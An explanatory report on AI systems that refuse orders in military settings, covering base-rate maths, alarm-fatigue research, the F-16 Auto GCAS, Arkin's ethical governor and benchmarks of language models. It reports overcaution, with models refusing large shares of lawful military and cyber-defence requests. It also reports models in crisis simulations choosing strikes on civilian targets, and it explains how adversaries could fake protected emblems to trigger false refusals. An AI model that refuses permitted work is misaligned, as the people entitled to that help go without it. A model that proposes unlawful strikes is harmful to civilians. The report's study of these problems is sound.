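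This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Guam. The article gives no source for the detail. The Navy blacked out the investigators' opinions in the report it released, and the remaining text doesn't mention the alarm. The alarm might also have stayed silent even if it had been switched on. According to the Naval Institute's article, the receiver's software may have been faulty or out of date. *Electronic Warfare* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the Navy had begun producing the SLQ-32 and installing it on ships before correcting problems found in its first operational tests. If the alarm had sounded, the crew would have had up to two minutes, enough time to launch the clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar.

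The gun was idle for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. He also said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit, but the Navy's findings contradict this. His reason for keeping it in manual is still sensible. A crew that thinks a machine warns too often or might fire too readily will tend to keep it from acting by itself.

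The crew had also learned from experience not to expect an attack. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, but they had never attacked an American warship. After the attack the Navy changed its rules of engagement. Looking back on its correspondent's coverage of Stark, Time wrote that "over-learning lessons can backfire". In July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes, also in the Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people.

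### Why most refusals could be wrong

The nuisance alarms at Guam did not necessarily come from bad engineering. When the thing an alarm looks for is rare, even an accurate alarm will mostly be wrong. Let b be the share of orders that are unlawful (the base rate), s the share of unlawful orders that the system refuses, and f the share of lawful orders that it wrongly refuses. The probability that a given refusal is correct is then

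P(unlawful | refused) = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the system refuses 99 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are unlawful and the system refuses 99 of them. It also refuses 999 of the 99,900 lawful orders. Of its 1,098 refusals, 99 are correct, or about 9 per cent.

Raising s to 100 per cent, so that the AI catches every unlawful order, increases the share of refusals that are correct only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Cutting f, the rate of false refusals, from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent increases that share to about half. If an adversary uses deception to raise f to 10 per cent, only about one refusal in a hundred is correct. Some attacks, covered in a later section, are meant to make a force give up on its AI in this way.

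A system may still be worth having even if ten out of eleven of its refusals are wrong. In the example, it prevents 99 unlawful attacks but makes 999 false refusals, which is worthwhile if false compliance does more than about ten times as much harm as a false refusal. But this holds only if people act on the refusals, and laboratory evidence gives reason to doubt that they would.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

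In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested how people respond to unreliable alarms. They gave students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, depending on the group. About nine in ten participants answered alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were genuine, so those in the 25 per cent group answered about a quarter of them. Most of the rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

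A commander who treated refusals like this, and could not tell correct ones from false ones, would accept about 9 per cent of the refusals in the example above, including about 9 of the 99 correct ones. Although the system would detect 99 per cent of unlawful orders, about 91 per cent of all unlawful orders would still go ahead.

What happened at Guam was an example of what Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called "disuse", the neglect of automation that could have helped. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review of research and accidents, they listed false alarms as a common cause. They called the opposite problem, relying on automation too much, "misuse". They also warned that designers who consider an alarm's accuracy but not how rare the danger is will produce alarms that people distrust.

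Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on without checking when it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested whether false alarms weaken only compliance and misses only reliance. They had 32 students track a moving target while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a set of gauges. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more.

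In a headquarters, compliance would mean accepting a refusal, and reliance would mean taking the lack of a refusal as a sign that the order is lawful. If the result carries over, officers who had seen many false refusals would override more refusals and also trust the orders the system let through less. That lower trust might be useful, because an officer who doubts the software's approval may check the target again.

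Other experiments found less harm in false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a simulated flying task while an alerting system helped them watch for other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but did the flying task better. The researchers concluded that a fairly high rate of false alerts can be justified because misses have such serious consequences. They also found no advantage in adding a third, intermediate level of alert, though they thought the idea needed more study. This is slight evidence that a graded response, such as "proceed with caution", would not solve the problem.

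The best evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect comes from real air traffic control. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five American facilities. The alerts warned controllers that two aircraft were about to come too close, and 47 per cent of them were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and their aircraft did not come too close more often.

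This seems to be because these controllers did not depend on the alert. They often acted before it sounded, because they had been watching the same aircraft on their own screens. A commander who gets a refusal from a drone 40 kilometres away may have no such independent view. The alerts were also right about half the time, which is far better than 9 per cent. By contrast, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined similar alerts in West African airspace, where experts reviewed 315 of them over 11 months and judged 313 to be false. When almost every alert is false, ignoring them is close to rational.

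One unreliable drone may not make pilots distrust the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes research in which fighter pilots worked with several simulated drones, one of them unreliable. The unreliable drone increased their workload, but the researchers found no evidence that it damaged the pilots' trust in the others. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that this was a single study and needed repeating. The study also concerned separate machines, and if every drone in a fleet ran the same refusal software, a pilot would have good reason to distrust all of them after one made mistakes.

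### The F-16 system that pilots kept

About three quarters of deaths in F-16 fighters happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Engineers had tried to prevent this with six warning systems, which together made no difference to the accident rate per flight hour. Pilots often found the warnings too early and annoying, and some ignored them or switched them off, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Pilots who had blacked out could not respond to even a good warning. The developers of the next system decided that it had to be "nuisance free" and able to fly the aircraft itself.

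That system, Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the U.S. Air Force, the software prompts the pilot when a crash is imminent. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a steep climb, then returns control to the pilot.

The designers gave it three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The system's main purpose therefore comes last. The software must not make a recovery that would itself endanger the aircraft, and it must not interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose, as fighter pilots often do. In practice it has to wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, because a pilot who has not acted by then is almost certainly in trouble. The designers set a very high threshold for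 intervening and accepted that the system would miss some crashes, but the laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of crashes of this kind.

The Air Force counted 1,670 automatic climbs over 103 test flights without a failure. Engineers then spent several years adjusting the predictions, safety margins and cockpit display to make unwanted climbs even rarer, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. These are test results, and the rate of unwanted climbs in ordinary squadron flying would be a fairer comparison with Guam's 18 alarms a day.

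The F-16 fleet began using the system in 2014. The research laboratory credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents. Air Force technicians were still maintaining the system on F-16s in March 2026.

Pilots did not want it at first. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" despite the lives at stake. It attributes pilots' later acceptance to interviews and surveys of pilots, a design that let them see what the system was doing, and repeated revision. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues found that early test pilots' trust depended on the rarity of nuisance climbs, training that let them check the system's reliability for themselves,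 and a manoeuvre that resembled what they would have done.

Once the system was in service, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found through interviews that most ordinary F-16 pilots trusted it, partly because of reports that it had saved lives. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware, and those who had triggered the system did not feel that it hurt their reputation. That last finding may not carry over to refusals, because an officer whose order the software declines as possibly illegal may well feel accused, unlike a pilot who passed out in a turn.

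### What would make commanders leave a refusing system on

The F-16 programme suggests that designers should set a limit on false refusals before they try to catch every unlawful order. The base-rate formula supports this, because when unlawful orders are rare, whether a refusal deserves attention depends mainly on the false-refusal rate, f. The limit would have to hold under deception as well as on a test range. The engineers of Auto GCAS never had this problem, because nobody was disguising the terrain.

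But a refusing system cannot adopt the F-16's order of priorities. If "do not impede" came before preventing unlawful attacks, the system would let doubtful strikes go ahead whenever stopping them might obstruct a lawful one. Pilots who accept a small risk of a missed warning in return for fewer interruptions are risking their own lives, while a commander who asks for fewer refusals is risking other people's. The F-16 also climbs automatically only when a crash is nearly certain, but the law's rule on doubt requires attackers to hold fire well before they are nearly certain that a strike would be unlawful. A designer could reduce this conflict by having the system pause and ask for a second look in doubtful cases and refuse outright only in clear ones, though too many pauses would also become a nuisance.

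Commanders would also need the system's reasons, in a form they could check quickly. The controllers in the study by Wickens and colleagues could look at their own screens and judge whether an alert was right. A refusal that came with the image, map entry or rule behind it would let a commander make a similar check and override the bad refusals without overriding all of them. A refusal without reasons would leave the commander with only the odds to judge by, and few people would accept many refusals when the odds were ten to one against them. It also would not reassure the Pentagon officials who already distrusted models that refuse.

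Correct refusals would be harder to prove than successful automatic climbs. After an automatic climb, there is a surviving pilot and a flight recording, and the story spreads through the squadron. A commander may never learn that a building the system refused to strike was full of patients, but will notice a false refusal as soon as the target opens fire. Commanders will therefore tend to think the system is worse than it is, unless the force investigates a sample of refusals afterwards and tells them how many were right.

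Finally, somebody has to know when the system is off. Commanders will sometimes have good reasons to disable it, as the controllers at Guam did, and forbidding this may only lead them to hide it. A named officer could approve each shutdown for a fixed period. The system would then come back on unless someone renewed the approval. At Guam, even a one-year limit would have forced the FAA to review its temporary block before August 1997.

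## Weapons designed to withhold fire from protected sites

In July 2006, US forces in southern Afghanistan found more than 100 Taliban fighters standing in rows in an open area. They considered bombing the group but decided not to after realizing the fighters were in a cemetery. The decision became public in September, when an NBC News correspondent published a photograph of the scene and the military confirmed what had happened, according to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*.

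The reason for holding fire is less certain. Officials did not state one explicitly, but said that the fighters were probably holding a funeral for insurgents killed nearby earlier that day, and that coalition forces hold themselves to a higher moral standard than their enemies. NBC reported that the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. It quoted an unnamed officer who had been excited to have the group in a drone's sights, and who described the officers' frustration when they realised they could not bomb the group.

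On these facts, the law would probably have allowed a strike. Attending a funeral does not make fighters immune, though any civilian mourners would have counted in the proportionality assessment. An AI that refused the strike as unlawful would therefore have made a false refusal, but one that held fire because the commander's rules put cemeteries off limits would have been following orders. Shany and Shereshevsky stress that the law permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, and they value people's ability to show more restraint than the law demands.

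Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, turned the incident into a test for software. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a simulated mission called "Taliban Muster in Cemetery", which re-enacts the event as the Associated Press reported it on 14 September 2006. They treated the human decision as the correct answer but attributed it to the laws of war, so the software encoded as law what NBC had reported as a rule of engagement. The design lets commanders set new rules of engagement for each mission but stores the laws of war permanently, so mistaking a rule of engagement for a law would be hard to correct in the field.

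### How the ethical governor decides

Arkin's group developed the ethical governor with funding from the US Army and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, explain how the governor works. When the program that controls a robot proposes an attack, the software goes through these steps:

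1. The robot's sensors classify what they detect, for example as a combatant or a noncombatant, and attach a certainty value. If the value is below the mission's threshold, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better view.
2. An "evidence generator" combines the sensor data with mission orders and outside intelligence. It turns them into logical statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a medical facility.
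3. The governor checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If even one applies, it stops the attack.
4. It then checks the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. At least one of them must require the attack, because permission alone is not enough.
5. Finally, it searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with little civilian harm. The harm it will accept depends on the target's military importance. If no combination is acceptable, it holds fire.

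When the governor stops an attack, it notifies the operator and names the prohibition.

One operator can cancel an attack immediately. To release a weapon that the governor has blocked, two people must each send a coded authorisation, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator must first read and acknowledge every prohibition involved, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using the override and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". This is too optimistic, since software that fails to detect a hospital may still attack it. Without the override, however, nobody could correct a false refusal during the mission.

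*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a report to the Army, describes an online survey in which 59 per cent of participants thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical participant was a young, well-educated American or Western European man who already liked robots, so the result may not hold for the general public.

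### How one wrong input changes the outcome

The governor's rule about cultural landmarks is short. It forbids an attack if the software has identified the target with enough certainty (D) and the target is near a cultural landmark (L). Let O mean that some rule of engagement requires the attack, and P that the expected civilian harm is acceptable. Leaving aside the other prohibitions, and writing ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the governor allows the attack when

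D ∧ ¬(D ∧ L) ∧ O ∧ P

which simplifies to

D ∧ ¬L ∧ O ∧ P

In the simulated mission, a drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. The control program proposes to fire. D and L are both true, so the governor stops the attack and reports the landmark as the reason. The table shows what happens when the fighters are somewhere else or the software has the wrong value for L, assuming that D, O and P are all true.

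| Where the fighters are | Value of L in the software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cemetery | True | The governor stops the attack, as its designers intended |
| Cemetery | False (wrong) | The attack goes ahead despite the rule |
| Open field | False | The attack goes ahead |
| Open field | True (wrong) | The governor stops a lawful attack |

The last row shows a false refusal. An outdated map could cause it, or an enemy could deliberately cause it by making the field look like a burial ground.

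The rule for targets includes a certainty value, but the rule for landmarks doesn't. An earlier step therefore has to determine how much evidence makes L true, and this sets a refusal threshold even if nobody calls it one. The threshold doesn't depend on the consequences of a refusal. Military importance is considered only at the fifth step, so a false landmark would protect a launcher about to fire on a barracks as completely as it would protect a few idle sentries.

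Each added prohibition also gives the system another way to refuse a lawful attack by mistake, and small error rates add up, as they do across the steps of a nuclear launch. If each of ten prohibitions wrongly blocked 1 per cent of lawful attacks, together they could block up to 10 per cent. An enemy trying to provoke a refusal needs to trigger only one of the ten.

Arkin and colleagues assumed that robots would be able to tell targets apart accurately and measure their own uncertainty, which they conceded was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to outperform humans eventually, thanks to faster processing, more sensors and data from many vantage points. These advantages would do more to prevent accidental mistakes than to defeat an enemy who stages a scene, because every camera might record the same false sign. A different kind of sensor could sometimes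 expose the deception. The group tested the governor only in simulation, as a proof of concept.

The same group designed another component, the "ethical adaptor", that can keep a robot from firing for the rest of a mission. It maintains a numerical score called "guilt", which does not imply that the robot feels anything. The score rises when a strike does more civilian harm than the software predicted, or when friendly personnel criticise the robot's conduct. As it rises, the component disables the weapons in stages, beginning with the most destructive. At the maximum score it disables all of them until a review after the mission. Until that review, the score can fall only if an operator overrides it. A convincing false report of civilian deaths could therefore do more than a false landmark, because it could protect targets that the robot had not yet found.

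### A weapon that can only abort

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argued for a much simpler design, which they call MinAI. They regarded Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at a fully ethical robot, but expected software that reasons about proportionality and rules of engagement to make serious mistakes. With MinAI, people choose the target in the normal way, and the weapon only looks for a short list of things it must not hit, including protected symbols and sites, signs of surrender, and people who are out of the fight. If it unexpectedly detects one, it aborts. They had in mind accidents such as a missile striking a Red Cross facility, or a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it.

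The main advantage of this design is that the software never starts an attack. Adding it to a weapon introduces only one new kind of mistake, which is aborting a lawful strike. If the software fails to recognise a hospital, the result is no worse than it would have been without it, unless the planners checked less carefully because they were relying on it. Almost all the objections to the design therefore concern false refusals and how easily an enemy could provoke them.

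Galliott and Scholz expected enemies to protect themselves with something resembling a red cross or red crescent. This would be illegal, as a later section explains, but they accepted that many fighters ignore the law. Their main answer was that the weapon would respond only to *unexpected* protected objects. Targeting staff deal with signs they already know about. If they conclude that the red cross on an ammunition store is false, they can presumably have the weapon disregard it.

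| | Planners knew about the sign | The sign appeared after planning |
|---|---|---|
| **Real sign** | Planners should cancel the strike; if they wrongly dismiss the sign, the weapon will not stop them | The weapon aborts correctly |
| **False sign** | Planners can dismiss the sign, and the strike goes ahead | The weapon aborts a lawful strike |

The rule works well against a false sign that has been up for weeks. It fails when the enemy adds one after planning, because the sign is then unexpected. Designers can't program the weapon to ignore late arrivals, because it is supposed to detect a real ambulance that pulls up after launch. Its camera may show no difference between a real ambulance and a false sign. The munition in this report's opening example would have aborted under the rule, because nobody had reported the tarpaulin on the shed.

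Shortening the time between the planners' last look at the target and the impact would give an enemy less opportunity. A live video link would be better, since a person could judge the sign when it appeared. But an enemy may jam the link, and the weapon then has to decide without human input.

The rule can also leave real hospitals unprotected. If planners wrongly decide that a hospital's emblem is false, they can list it as expected, which removes the safeguard from a site that needs it. A commander who intended to commit a crime could do the same. The design therefore protects much less against bad judgement before an attack than against surprises during it.

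Galliott and Scholz also proposed checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross, which might reveal misused emblems. This check is useful for permanent buildings, but armies' own medical units also carry the emblem, and a mobile aid station may not be on any list. An emblem's absence from the records is therefore weak evidence that it is false. The check also takes time, so it is more likely to help in planning a second strike than to save the first. Galliott and Scholz thought that wide-area surveillance might detect later attempts at the same trick, which seems plausible if an enemy uses it often.

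Their last safeguard is a log of every abort, which would help a force prove misuse of the emblem and find out how many of its aborts were wrong. If the weapon also sent back its images, staff could reassess the sign and order a new strike with the sign listed as expected. A provoked refusal would then waste one sortie and some time. The delay might not matter much against a bunker, but a mobile launcher could be gone by then.

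Countermeasures can weaken the moral case for Galliott and Scholz's weapon, though they conclude that the case "remains undiminished". Suppose, with invented figures, that real protected people or objects turn up unexpectedly in 5 of 1,000 strikes, and that the weapon detects all of them. If hitting one does ten times as much harm as a false refusal, the software is worth having as long as it makes fewer than 50 false refusals. An enemy who uses false signs to raise the number from 20 to 100 makes the software do more harm than good. The case for the software therefore depends on how often enemies use false signs, and it may still be strong, particularly against those who rarely do.

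They also wanted to publish the software and its training data so that researchers everywhere could find its weaknesses. They doubted that altered markings like those in the stop-sign experiments, covered in a later section, would mislead a real weapon at every distance and angle. Publication would probably improve the software over time, but it would also let an enemy test false signs in advance, at least until the next update.

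### What militaries and companies had built by 2026

The Belfer Center's white paper describes software that recognises humanitarian symbols and pauses attacks as existing technology. It cites a study by CNA (2022), an American research organisation, which discusses "potential applications" of AI that could draw on existing techniques. CNA presents these as opportunities to reduce civilian harm, so the study is not evidence that any force has such software in service.

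Athena AI, an Australian company, has built part of what Galliott and Scholz wanted. Its vision software draws boxes around objects and can flag red cross and red crescent symbols, as well as people who appear to have their hands raised in surrender. *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023) describes a three-day experiment with the software at the Australian Defence Force Academy but gives no results. The first day was spent preparing and recording scenarios, such as vehicles approaching a checkpoint. Cadets worked through them without the AI on the second day and with it on the third. If the same cadets took part on both days, practice alone could have improved their decisions. Christine Boshuijzen-Van Burken, a researcher on the project, wanted to learn how soldiers would react when the system misidentified a camera with a large lens as a gun.

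The software in the experiment advised people and did not control a weapon. In a product sheet, Athena AI (2023) described it as decision support for targeting, promised faster strikes and better compliance with the law, and listed the Australian Army's headquarters among its main customers. In a presentation, the Australian drone maker Skyborne (2023) named Athena AI in connection with the onboard computer of the Cerberus, a portable drone that carries 40-millimetre munitions. But installing vision software on an armed drone does not in itself make the drone abort when it detects an emblem.

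American targeting staff have a different kind of check. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* described software that the data company Palantir demonstrated in 2025. Before a target goes forward, operators must search the surrounding area in several databases, always including the US military's No Strike List of civilian facilities. Other AI tools can look for civilians in recent videos, photographs and news reports, and staff confirm or reject what they find. People make the final decision. Palantir wants to add these newer sources partly because the No Strike List can be out of date, a problem that also weakens checks against Red Cross records.

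Commanders choose the search radius, which works much like a refusal threshold. Doubling it from 250 to 500 metres quadruples the area, so if protected sites are evenly spread, the software will flag about four times as many. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, welcomed such tools but blamed restrictive rules for a missed chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. He also thought the tools would be of little use in a war with China, where a force might have to strike thousands of targets a day. An unnamed defence official told the magazine that such speed would put civilians at greater risk.

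In 2026 the Pentagon still had no specific requirement that targeting software recognise aid workers or other humanitarian actors, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The article found that protected emblems appeared to be missing from the data used to train military models, or that the models treated them as background noise. It proposed pass/fail tests in which software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. It acknowledged that enemies might misuse emblems or corrupt the training data, but argued that this would not release an attacker from the duty to protect civilians.

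That is legally correct, but such a test would measure only one of the two errors. Software would pass if it never recommended a strike, or if it ruled out every target with a red cross painted on it, which is what an enemy would hope for. A better test would also include lawful targets under false emblems, along with evidence that might expose them, and count how many of these the software wrongly ruled out.

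## Language models that refuse lawful military requests

Armies also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to answer staff officers' questions, summarise intelligence and draft plans. The makers of these models train them on examples of requests to decline, chosen mostly with the general public in mind, instead of giving them a written list of prohibitions like the one in Arkin's ethical governor. The models extend the pattern to new requests in ways that are hard to predict. For example, a model trained to refuse would-be bombers may also refuse an officer who needs to find roadside bombs and asks how insurgents hide them.

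### How often models refuse soldiers' questions

In March 2026, EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for the military, published a test of whether models refuse lawful military requests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans wrote the questions without help from AI, and the main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. They looked for questions that soldiers often ask but that a model might treat as unsafe.

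The researchers sorted the answers in two steps. Software first searched each answer for phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I can't". If it found one, a second language model classified the answer as a refusal, a deflection or a lack of information. Refusals cited safety or policy, while deflections changed the subject or offered only generalities. Blank responses, which probably came from separate filters, had their own category.

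The researchers first tried using the judge alone to measure false refusals, but the violent content triggered the judge's own safety training, and it marked many complete answers as refusals.

The table gives results for some of the public models. In these rows, fewer than 1 per cent of answers fell into the remaining category, lack of information.

| Model | Answered (%) | Deflected (%) | Blank (%) | Refused (%) |
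|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 97.3 |

DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions and GPT-5 Nano the fewest. Training on military material did not solve the problem by itself. EdgeRunner's own 20B model, a military version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answered 3.0 per cent of the questions, the same as the original. FitzGerald and colleagues then removed most of this model's refusals, with a small average drop in its performance on other tasks.

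The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures do not show how often a model would refuse in an ordinary working day. If one in twenty of a headquarters' questions resembled theirs, and a model refused 95 per cent of those and none of the rest, it would refuse just under 5 per cent of all questions. But the refusals would fall mainly on questions about weapons and violence, which are much of what an army needs to ask about.

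EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells an alternative to the models that did badly. The veterans' questions are not public, so outsiders cannot easily check whether all of them were as legitimate as the company believes. The scoring method would have counted an evasive answer as a real one if it contained none of the listed phrases, which would make the models look more helpful than they were. Three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6 per cent of the time, but they could make the same mistakes, and the researchers had not yet measured the judge's accuracy against human labels.

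Wording also made a large difference. The researchers had three language models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and every model tested answered a larger share of these than of the originals. Command R+ answered 17.5 per cent of the originals and 69.3 per cent of the variations. Perhaps the AI-written versions were milder, or less like the way soldiers talk. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, so the test is probably better for comparing models than for measuring how often any of them refuses.

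FitzGerald and colleagues want military models that never refuse a legitimate question. This goal is more ambitious than the "minimal refusal rates" in the OpenAI papers that The Intercept obtained. They would keep some other safety training, such as training against harassment. But their test measures only false refusals, so it would not detect false compliance, in which a model answers a request it should refuse.

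### Whether particular words cause refusals

*ARMOR 2025* found far fewer refusals. Its 519 multiple-choice questions come from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most of the 21 models tested, declining nine questions, or 1.7 per cent. Most models refused none, including GPT-5 Mini, which had refused 94.7 per cent of EdgeRunner's questions.

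The two tests set very different tasks. A typical *ARMOR 2025* question describes a situation, and the model must choose which of three statements matches the rule. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand to keep out violence, so that any refusals would reflect a failure to understand doctrine and not a reaction to violent words. This also removed most of the language that causes refusals in practice.

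Certain words seem to have triggered some of the refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused questions about weapons control status, the orders that tell a crew when it may fire, and the researchers suspected that the terms "engage" and "hostile intent" were the cause. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused questions about the law of neutrality, possibly because borders and sovereignty are politically sensitive. These explanations rest on very few cases, since Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only three questions in total. The paper is also inconsistent about DeepSeek R1, which it describes as refusing questions in nine categories but lists with only seven refusals.

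The evidence from cyber defence is better. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders in an approved exercise, so the researchers counted every refusal, including evasive or uselessly general answers, as a mistake. Across three models from 2024, the overall refusal rate was 12.2 per cent, ranging from 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

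Models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained security-sensitive words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the rate of 11.2 per cent for other requests. This difference does not necessarily mean that the models simply react to forbidden words, though *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for general readers, comes close to saying so.

The study's figures suggest that the models refuse requests that resemble an attack overall, whatever the exact words. The three rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained a listed word, and that such requests account for roughly 13 per cent of refusals. The researchers also trained software to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.57 using only the listed words and any statements of authorisation, and 0.83 using a numerical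 representation of the whole request's meaning.

Much defensive work resembles an attack. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening, which means closing weaknesses an intruder could use, and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused no requests about reading system logs. A soldier studying an enemy's weapons or tactics faces the same problem as these students, and changing a few words would only sometimes avoid a refusal.

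Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 13.7 per cent when the researchers rewrote those requests without the statement. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of words, because the tasks stayed the same. But the published rates imply fewer than 150 such requests, so the fall amounts to only about a dozen refusals. The highest rate in the study, 50 per cent for requests with both a sensitive word and a statement of authorisation, seems to rest on only about ten requests.

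Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of authority because people who want to misuse a model often make them. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes a related problem in criminal law, where small models running on an organisation's own computers refused more when told the context was legal. A model that receives only text cannot distinguish an officer's real authority from a false claim of it. Campbell and colleagues recommend that authorisation reach the model as a signal from the computer system, which could check the user's identity and role. Military networks already identify their users, so this seems more practical for an army than for a public chatbot.

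### Whether the same models refuse unlawful requests

Commanders might tolerate many false refusals if the same models reliably avoided helping with unlawful attacks, but tests suggest that they do not, and sometimes the model itself proposes the violation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 choose actions for nations in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes chose to strike civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. A safeguard that only checks the user's request would not catch a violation the model proposes, because the user may have asked only for a plan.

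*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals and legal compliance together. It tested nine models on 136 battle scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, each with a legal problem such as human shields or a military target beside a protected site. Three experts in military law wrote checklists that other language models used to score the answers.

| Model | Scenarios refused (%) | Compliance with the law (%) |
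|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9 | 79.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7 | 38.5 |

Across the nine models Li and colleagues tested, those that refused more also tended to follow the law better, with a correlation of about 0.7. The paper's conclusion that refusal rates are "completely decoupled" from compliance is too strong. Most of the correlation comes from the three least compliant models, which are small enough for an army to run on a laptop in the field. They refused almost nothing and often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Among the three most compliant models, the one that refused least complied best. A low refusal rate can therefore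 mean that a model handles legal problems well or that it fails to identify them.

The refusals also depended on where a conflict took place. The three commercial models at the top refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, although the researchers had removed the names of countries and places. No model refused any scenario from post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence and the legal problems were comparable. A force's software could therefore refuse a task in one war that it would perform in another, for reasons unrelated to the law.

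Teaching models more law may not fix this. In a non-military study, *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model versions for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed an exception in the case at hand. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time. In most cases they discussed why the rule should not apply, but they often still did not help. A military model might similarly correctly explain why a strike is lawful and then decline to plan it.

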